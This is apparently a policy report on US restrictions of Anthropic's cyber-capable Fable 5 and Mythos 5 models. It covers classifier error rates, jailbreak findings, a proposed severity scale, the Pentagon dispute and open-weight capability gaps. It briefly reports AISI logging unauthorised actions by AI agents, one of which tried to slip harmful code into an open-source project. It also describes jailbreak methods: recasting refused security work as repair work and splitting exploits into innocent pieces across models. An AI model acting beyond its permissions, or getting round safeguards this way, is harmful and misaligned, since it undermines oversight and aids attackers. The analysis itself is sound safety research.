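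| Invented example | Narrow margin: blocked | Narrow margin: answered | Wide margin: blocked | Wide margin: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 99 | 1 |
| 99,900 harmless requests | 999 | 98,901 | 4,995 | 94,905 |

The wide margin catches nine more harmful requests and blocks 3,996 more harmless ones. About 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless because harmful requests are so rare. Whether the wide margin is justified depends on what those nine requests could have done. It probably is if they would have produced working attacks on a power grid, but it isn't if they would have produced something any search engine can find.

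Someone who keeps trying can succeed despite the wide margin. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. This is another reason to review accounts, since a developer can close one long before its hundredth blocked request.

A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once, and engineers can measure whether it does. But setting the margin on a given classifier means choosing between risks, so an official worried about power grids and a programmer with a deadline could agree on every measurement and still choose different settings.

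Public evidence on Fable 5's error rates is patchy. Anthropic reported at launch that under 5% of sessions fell back to a weaker model, but that figure includes correct blocks as well as false alarms. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the fallback. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* relays a complaint that even a request to write secure code set off the safeguards. Yet the security company Endor Labs saw no refusals across the 200 security-related coding tasks it gave Fable 5. These reports can all be true, because small changes in wording or setting may affect a classifier, but none gives an overall false-alarm rate.

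A high catch rate can also be misleading, because an attacker may learn something useful before being blocked. In one of Anthropic's tests, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts to build exploits for the code engine in Google's Chrome browser, but only after an average of 27 turns.

### What the Amazon report showed

The most detailed outside account of Amazon's findings comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic showed her the report privately, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but when the researchers presented the job as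 ordinary repair work, the model did it. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

Moussouris does not consider this a bypass, because defenders' work is to find, fix and test flaws. What she calls test scripts may include the exploit demonstration that Anthropic acknowledged, because a script that tests a repair often has to try the attack the repair should stop.

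Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the flaws Fable 5 had found. For the single exploit, Anthropic tested eight models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

If these results are right, an attacker would have gained very little from the outputs in Amazon's report. The results do not show what else the technique could make the model do. Testing on code with known or planted flaws can show whether a model does something it should refuse, but it may not show whether the technique unlocks the ability that made Mythos worrying, which is finding deep, unknown flaws. To find that out, testers would have to try the technique on problems that only a Mythos-class model can solve. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its post does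 not describe such a test.

Anthropic also chose the comparison models and ran the tests itself. Amazon helped review the evidence. That is some reassurance, although Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and the source of the complaint. An independent laboratory that had the report could repeat the comparison fairly easily.

CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the order. The letter is good evidence that defenders valued the models, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the report.

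### What the retrained classifier achieved

The classifier that Anthropic trained during the suspension blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that the classifier catches the request but doesn't change what the model is able to do.

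The 99% figure therefore applies to one technique that Anthropic already knew about and does not estimate how often the safeguards would stop a new technique. Anthropic did not publish how many attempts it made or how much the attempts varied.

The company acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted something like this when she argued that nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders.

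By September, Anthropic had moved some way towards her position. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the model lets every user look for flaws in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. It still blocks searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need because they often lack the source. Anthropic's policy also lets Fable 5.1 write inputs that demonstrate a flaw, but not working exploits. Much of what Amazon reported in June would therefore apparently have been allowed on a more capable model less than three months later. No government objection is publicly known. This suggests that the June dispute was at least partly about which uses to block, and not only about whether Fable's safeguards could block them.

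According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published its methods or results. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, CAISI's testers, who work inside the Commerce Department, thought highly of the same safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate on 12 June. That could be because CAISI finished its tests after the order, or because officials were worried about something the tests did not cover.

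### What outside testers found

AISI, the British government's testing body, provided the most informative independent evidence on Fable 5. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably make it finish a long one. AISI was still testing when Anthropic launched the model. It warned that it had little time and that its methods were new to this kind of task, so the hours it spent do not show how Fable 5 compares with other models.

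Anthropic's public bug bounty, which pays people for successful jailbreaks, tested Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Participants made around 100,000 attempts, which the company equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a particular task. These results are less reassuring about Fable 5 than they first appear, because participants attacked a different model, had no API access for automated attacks and could not rewind a conversation after a block. A private bounty on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions and no successes.

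The AISI and bounty results are consistent, because the bounty required completed tasks, while AISI also counted answers to single questions. Still, a few experts with better access made more visible progress in days than a crowd did in 1,000 hours, so total testing time is a poor measure of how thoroughly anyone has tested a safeguard.

Anthropic had said it expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI's interim results roughly match that expectation for long attacks but not for single questions. Whether several days is enough depends on how quickly the company notices an attack and responds. In Anthropic's own testing, an automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7, which suggests that Fable 5 was at least a large improvement.

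The same pattern appears across the industry. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) based its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on two years of tests. According to Computer Weekly's coverage of the report, the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive model generations. Yet its testers could still get past every system in some way, and protection varied between companies, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI testers got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. A rule that banned any model with a known jailbreak would probably have banned every model AISI tested.

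Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce known exploits with Fable 5.1. It never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, its testers got one by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces and using a second, weaker model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well unaided. If that is wrong, a classifier on Fable 5.1 would have trouble stopping such attacks, because the finished attack never reaches it.

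### How the proposed severity scale works

Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, so that companies and officials can describe a jailbreak in the same terms. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before.

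An assessor rates the jailbreak on four criteria, adds up the ratings and converts the total into a level. The last column below illustrates how the criteria apply to Amazon's finding, based on the accounts of Anthropic and Moussouris. It is not an official score.

| Criterion | What earns a low rating | What earns a high rating | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level help with severe consequences | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
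| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets and kinds of attack | Above zero, since it worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try | Fairly low, given the manual steps |
| Discoverability | Needs months of specialist work, or stays confidential | Already public | Low at first, higher once people described it publicly |

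If capability gain, the first row, is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, whatever its other ratings. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would therefore get the lowest possible score. If a tester showed that the technique could uncover flaws that other models could not find, the other three ratings would count and the level could rise considerably.

Anthropic published this rule just after a dispute it would have won under the rule. That is a reason for caution, but measuring a jailbreak against existing tools is sensible. The company's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, which was made public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had let a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

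The total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for instance, if a jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in common software or if no quick fix exists.

Anthropic already uses the scale in its reporting. In June it emphasised that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In September it wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The second claim is weaker in one respect, because a broad jailbreak that is hard to discover or use might not count as critical.

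### Could a score trigger a government order?

Giving a technical score legal force has a precedent. In 2019, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency directed federal agencies to repair critical flaws in their internet-facing systems within 15 days and high-severity flaws within 30. It used an established scoring system for software flaws and scanned the systems itself. The score set a deadline for repairs, a much milder consequence than withdrawing a product from all its users.

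A jailbreak score would have helped in June even without legal force, because officials would have had to say which rating they disputed, and Anthropic could have answered with a specific test. But the draft scoring system is not ready to trigger deployment limits automatically.

The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on what else is available that day. A legal rule would have to specify the comparison models and the date, or a developer could search for an obscure tool that reduces the measured gain to zero. If several companies released equally dangerous models with equally weak safeguards, each could also use the others' models as the comparison, and a jailbreak of any one of them might be scored as providing no gain.

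Adding up the ratings could also understate a serious risk. A jailbreak that gave expert help but was known to only one group might get a moderate total, even if that group were a foreign intelligence service. Assessors could raise the level, but then the outcome would depend on their discretion, which a legal trigger is supposed to limit. The scale also covers only cyberattacks, so it could not support an order about biological weapons.

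Anthropic's draft does not specify who would have final authority over a score. The developer can score a jailbreak fastest, but it has an obvious interest in a low score. Amazon had the evidence in June, but it sells access to Anthropic's models and competes with other AI companies. CAISI is the natural choice in the United States, if it reproduces the jailbreak itself and publishes at least the four ratings. A score of CJS-3 or above, confirmed this way, would be reasonable grounds for a formal review with a deadline. Shutting a model down should require more evidence, such as signs that attackers are already using the jailbreak.

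### What each tester can see

| | Developer | Government testers | Firms the developer hires | Other outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The weights, the classifiers and recent user traffic | Early models and safeguards if the developer agrees, plus secret intelligence | A near-final model or a stand-in, often with set tasks | The public product |
| Staff and time | Anthropic doubled its team on Fable's safeguards in the month before launch | CAISI has roughly 30 people; AISI has a much larger budget | From 20 hours to about ten days in published examples | Varies widely |
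| Incentives | Wants to launch, but also to avoid a disaster | No sales to protect, but depends on companies' cooperation and answers to politicians | Wants to find flaws and to be hired again | Free to publish, and may gain attention from a dramatic result |

Only the developer can see how its safeguards perform across millions of real conversations, so it can estimate the rate of false alarms better than anyone else and may notice an attack that no tester thought of. But it cannot easily show outsiders that its estimates are right without exposing customers' data or helping attackers.

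Academics usually have to work from what companies publish. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares that system card with earlier Anthropic cards and with those of OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the reporting is, and includes no tests of the models. Researchers who test Fable 5 through its app have to search separate logs to find out which answers came from Opus 4.8.

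AISI had combined independence with unusually deep access. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, writes that Anthropic had given government researchers unreleased configurations, early safeguards and classifier data. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the testers with finding universal jailbreaks tailored to its defences, which the company used to improve its filters.

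*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September to give AISI its latest model before release. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) said that AISI would reportedly not get new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. This would be the second time in a month that Anthropic had withheld a model from AISI.

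The reason is not public. Ticong notes that AISI had recently recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during cyber tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project, but a person rejected it. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developer's cyber safeguards. Anthropic afterwards paused some external cyber evaluations, which may explain part of the change. Another possible reason is the secret US review framework, which might restrict sharing with foreign governments.

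Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 included findings in AISI's own words, some of them unflattering. The cyber safeguard results for Fable 5.1, by contrast, come from Anthropic and private testing firms. The firms did serious work, but Anthropic reviewed their transcripts and decided which of the reported breaks its policy allowed. Government testers could make that decision independently only if they had a right to access the model and its safeguards. Anthropic gave AISI access voluntarily and could end it at any time.

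## Can a government use this power without favouritism?

Officials who can test a model and block it can also abuse that power. The Center for American Progress describes three hypothetical abuses. An administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. It could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, perhaps a company in which the president's family had invested. It could also secretly require changes to a model's outputs before allowing its release.

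Officials could show much of this favouritism without openly refusing anything. Anthropic released three generations of Fable in five months, so a delay of a few weeks would take away a large part of a model's time at the frontier. Officials could present the delay as caution.

Companies already have ways to seek favour. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that some developers made sizable donations to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for regulatory exemptions. These donations are a reason for safeguards, although they do not show that anyone bought a decision.

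### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The most detailed account of how that relationship broke down is Judge Rita Lin's 27 August ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic offered national security users special models called Claude Gov. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon worked under these limits for about two years, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

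In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing, and thought existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

On 24 February 2026, the department's head, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said he would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created in 2010 mainly to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits.

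Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with the company. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

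More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

Both restrictions were deployment limits, since they controlled what a model could do for a customer. The government penalised a developer for keeping them, and in June it acted against the same developer because it considered another limit too weak. State control can therefore loosen limits as well as tighten them. An official who can delay a release could use that power to make a developer drop a restriction elsewhere.

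The dispute also exposed a weakness in self-governance. Anthropic's two limits were only contract terms. Anthropic could not shut down Claude Gov or see how the Pentagon used it, so it depended on the Pentagon to comply.

### The government's case

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, was the only outside group to file a brief supporting the government in the related appeal in Washington. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But it objects to a supplier becoming part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations", because officials, unlike companies, answer to the public for how they conduct a war.

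For example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack would have little time to wait for an answer.

These are good reasons to choose another supplier. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition. But these reasons do not justify making a firm that sells boots to the army stop using Claude in its own offices, as Hegseth's order did. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised that requirement.

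The government also argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic, because nobody can fully inspect a large AI model and a future version might contain restrictions the Pentagon had not accepted. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer warned in May of a "very real prospect of new red lines". However, the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Anthropic differed from other developers in its conduct, including its public insistence on limits.

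### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public statements, and had given it no fair chance to respond. Michael had complained in a memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Lin treated this as direct evidence of motive. She also found that the 2010 law applied to covert sabotage by an adversary, not to an open contract dispute. According to the law firm Jones Walker, her final order made the March injunction permanent.

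Challenges under the other statute, passed in 2018, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent uses they considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

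The judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The majority thought it did not, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen Henderson replied in her dissent that Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon found unreasonable. If she is right, a developer with enforceable safeguards would be easier to exclude than one with unenforceable safeguards.

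The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott. The appeals court's deference is easier to defend for the narrower exclusion, because a military must be able to choose its own tools. Lin's account of the motive is more convincing because she could quote officials' complaints about Anthropic's rhetoric.

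Both results may not be final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

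### Was the June 12 order retaliation?

Lin's findings are about the Pentagon dispute, and no court has decided why the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. But the same administration had punished the same company for its speech less than four months earlier, which is a good reason for suspicion.

Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Rozenshtein also cites a report that officials had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, safety alone does not explain why officials restricted only Anthropic.

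Officials also gave different reasons for the controls. David Sacks said they would end once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that another official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. In the Pentagon case, Lin took changing explanations as a sign that the official reason was a pretext. The different explanations in June may only mean that the two officials had not coordinated.

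Hegseth's remark is weaker evidence than it looks, because he did not sign the order. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the main figures, and quotes a source calling Bessent "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth. Allies of the administration denied that the Pentagon dispute played a role.

The warning came from Amazon, which had invested heavily in Anthropic and stood to lose money if Anthropic failed, so officials probably did not invent the concern. That does not explain why they responded with a 90-minute deadline and a ban on every foreign user.

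The government's treatment of OpenAI is better evidence against retaliation. Two weeks after the 12 June order to Anthropic, the government had OpenAI restrict GPT-5.6, although OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the administration. This suggests officials were worried about hacking ability in general. But they made a request to OpenAI before launch, whereas they had sent Anthropic an order after launch. They had also faced two weeks of criticism by the time they approached OpenAI, so that decision cannot prove what they intended on 12 June.

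The Commerce Department lifted its controls after 18 days, whereas Hegseth's designation had no end date. Some officials had also begun working with Anthropic again by the spring. Lin's order describes constructive talks about Mythos at the White House in April, and news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using the model. Lin saw this cooperation as inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. It also suggests that the June order was not motivated by hostility to Anthropic, since an administration determined to destroy the company would be unlikely to have sought its help.

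Officials probably had a real security concern, and the earlier dispute may have made them quicker to dismiss Anthropic's answers. Their action could still be unlawful. Under the test Lin applied, once a company shows that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action, the government must prove that it would have done the same thing anyway. For the June letter, the question is whether Lutnick would have sent the same one to OpenAI if Amazon had found the same jailbreak in an OpenAI model.

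The public record is not enough to determine whether a government can use this power without favouritism. It does not show whether Lutnick consulted Hegseth, what government experts wrote about Amazon's report, or what would have happened if OpenAI had refused the request. Anthropic learned the Pentagon's detailed reasons only because it sued. It did not sue over the June order, so the Commerce Department never had to produce comparable documents.

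### Testing the proposed protections

In his June essay, Amodei argued that any law letting the government block models should protect against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions." The main proposals would address different abuses.

| Protection | Abuse it could catch | Cost in speed or secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | A stricter standard for a critic than for an ally | Slow to write and update; may reveal what officials test for |
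| Written reasons | An irrelevant motive, or a demand about a model's opinions | Hours or days of drafting; some details must stay classified |
| Time limit | A restriction that officials prolong to win concessions | Officials must renew the order if the danger continues |
| Independent technical findings | An invented or exaggerated danger | Days of testing; more people learn how the jailbreak works |
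| Court review | Retaliation, or an order with no legal basis | Weeks or months; judges need access to sensitive evidence |
| Congressional override | Abuse that the law allows | Little delay if the order applies first, but the remedy is slow |

Published criteria alone would not prevent favouritism. Congress had defined a supply-chain risk in both statutes, but Hegseth still applied the term to a supplier that disagreed with him. A technical threshold, such as a model's ability to complete a specified attack, would be harder to interpret loosely. Officials should also have to say which other models meet the threshold, because otherwise they could apply a fair rule to only one company.

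Written reasons take little effort and would probably help the most. The 2010 law required Hegseth to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work. He sent six identical notices without that explanation, and Congress did not ask for more. But Michael's short memo gave Lin some of her best evidence of retaliation. She also relied on an August ruling by the Washington appeals court about the Chinese company Hesai. Before labelling an organisation a security risk, officials must normally disclose their unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing, unless they can show a specific need for urgency. A spreading jailbreak might justify acting first and letting the developer reply immediately afterwards.

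A 30-day limit would not have shortened the June order, because that order ended sooner. It would be more useful against a permanent designation like Hegseth's, or against the conditions Lutnick left in place, which have no known end date.

Independent technical findings might have stopped the Pentagon's designation early. Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, but the company lacked the access to do so, and the government later dropped the claim. The department's rules required the risk assessment to come from its under secretary for intelligence, who was not part of the negotiations, but Michael wrote it himself. An independent tester would be less useful against selective enforcement. If officials sent it only one company's model, the tester could report a real flaw and still serve an unfair purpose.

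A court can examine motive, which a technical body cannot. Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, about as long as the June controls lasted. But in April the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's view that the case involved a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Congress could make the outcome depend less on the court by requiring officials to prove that they would have treated any other developer the same way.

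The Center for American Progress suggests letting Congress override the executive's decisions. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), any such override would have to go to the president, who could veto it. Congress could avoid this problem by making long restrictions lapse unless it approved them. Even then, a majority from the president's party might approve an order against his critics.

Secret demands about a model's opinions are the hardest abuse to catch, because a company that gives in has no reason to sue. Nothing suggests that the changes OpenAI made to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration affected its political answers, but outsiders cannot currently check because the federal review framework is secret. A duty to disclose every change that officials request, except for the technical details of safeguards, would let them check.

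### Favouritism by developers

Developers can also show favouritism when they choose who gets trusted access. Anthropic's Glasswing partners include its investor Amazon. Including Amazon makes sense for security because so many organisations run their software on its servers, but early access could also help Amazon against competitors. A developer could even give one political party a new model before an election, just as an administration could.

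Some of the same protections would work here with little downside. A developer could publish its eligibility rules, give rejected applicants a reason, and let an outside auditor compare the applications it accepted with those it refused. It could also set a date when early access ends, so that a partner's head start does not become permanent. Publishing the full list of partners would be riskier, because attackers would learn where to look for the less restricted models.

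Courts offer less help against a company than against the government. The First Amendment restrains only the government, and American antitrust law usually lets a business choose its customers. But an applicant that Anthropic rejects can try OpenAI, and neither company can threaten it with prosecution. A developer under a federal order has no other government to turn to, so safeguards against favouritism should be stricter for officials than for companies.

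When developers and officials choose trusted partners together, as the June executive order provides, either could stop the other from favouring a friend, but they could also agree to favour the same one. An auditor would therefore need to see both sides' choices.

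## Do limits work when similar models are available elsewhere?

Even a fair restriction, based on good technical evidence, prevents only the harm that people cannot do with another model. This is true whether a developer or a government imposes it. A rough formula is:

benefit of a limit = average capability gap × how long the gap lasts

The gap is the difference between the restricted model and the best alternative a would-be attacker can get. That alternative might be an open-weight model, a foreign company's hosted model, or an illegally resold account with an American developer.

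Suppose a new model can complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks and the best alternative can complete 20. The alternative improves steadily and catches up after six months. The gap shrinks from 40 tasks to zero, averaging 20, so a six-month limit is worth 20 × 6 = 120 "task-months". Ignoring the alternative would give 60 × 6 = 360, three times as much. An 18-day limit, the length of the June export controls, would be worth about 23. A year-long limit would still be worth only 120, because the second six months would add nothing.

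The formula counts only attackers, so if a limit also shuts out defenders, their loss has to be subtracted from the benefit. It also treats every task as equally harmful, although the last step of an attack often matters more than all the earlier ones.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

The best open-weight models are about four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, according to recent estimates. In July, AISI matched open-weight models with closed models that scored about the same, then counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on individual hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack against a company network, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

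The research organisation Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months on general ability in early 2026. The gap is wider on its cyber index. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

British and American government testers examined another Chinese model, Kimi K3, within a week of its release by Moonshot AI on 16 July. They gave it 41 known flaws in the code engine of Google's Chrome browser and asked it to build exploits (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*,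 2026). These scores give credit for partial progress. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the best US models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. So for an attacker who needs a finished exploit, the gap was larger than the difference in scores.

On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the best US models reached 28.5. But Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' abilities, not what a member of the public could get each model to do.

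The security company Irregular reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model the company had tested to solve one of its multi-stage attack scenarios, but it solved none of the hardest tasks, which involve research on real targets.

Moonshot's next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came much closer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the first attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi also completed a harder version once, which Mythos 5 narrowly failed to do, and neither completed the hardest network. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42. These are too few attempts to say which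 model is better, and the networks had no human defenders.

| Comparison | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, individual hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from Mythos 5's release to Kimi's weights |
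| Epoch AI, general ability | Best available in early 2026 | 4 months on average |

The Kimi K3.1 Pro result is the most relevant to the June 12 order. Moonshot published the weights in November, so anyone could download a model that did about as well on these tests as one the US government had restricted five months earlier. A permanent ban on Mythos 5 would probably have lost most of its value against hackers by the end of the year.

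The best closed models had moved ahead again by then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, solved the institute's hardest network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. A developer or government can therefore gain a few months each time it restricts a new frontier model, but it cannot keep any particular ability scarce for long.

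### What defenders can do with the time

Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April gave some defenders a head start. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Project Glasswing partners used this time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, though these may not all have been repaired. Anthropic published the analysis and has an interest in showing that its policy worked.

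There is some outside evidence of repairs. Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in remarks for its annual report that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies were also fixing hundreds in a single update. Horne credited AI in general, so some of these repairs would have happened without restricted access to Mythos.

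A security fix can also help attackers if it reaches users slowly. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 analyzed fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. With about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out what the fixes repaired and built an attack that could steal saved passwords from anyone who loaded a web page. The researchers compromised six recent Firefox releases this way. Defenders therefore need a long enough head start to deliver updates as well as write them.

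Defenders also need access to the model. The June 12 order kept Glasswing partners from using Mythos 5 for two weeks, while foreign developers continued to work on their own models. The order may have stopped some attacks, but it did not give defenders a head start with Mythos 5. Trusted access is a much better way to gain time than withdrawal, although its value depends on choosing the right users.

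The best model may matter most to the most capable attackers. A criminal who will break into any poorly protected office can use an older model, but an intelligence service pursuing one well-defended target might need something like GPT-6 Astra, since AISI's hardest network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Restricting frontier models could prevent some of the worst attacks even if it did little about ordinary crime. However, a powerful government can steal a model, rent access through a front company, or train its own. The limit probably has most effect on skilled groups without the support of an AI laboratory.

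### What attackers do with open models

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November, provides evidence that many attackers do not need a model like Mythos. It concerns attack frameworks, programs that let AI agents carry out much of a break-in. Developers originally made them for red teams, who attack an organisation with its permission to test its defences. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that criminals and state-sponsored groups now use the most prominent framework, Artex, which was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

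The NCSC linked the rise since September to the combination of these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". This is the best available evidence that attackers find substitutes for restricted models. It does not show how many attackers used open-weight models and how many used resold access to closed ones, which matters because a developer can still close a resold account.

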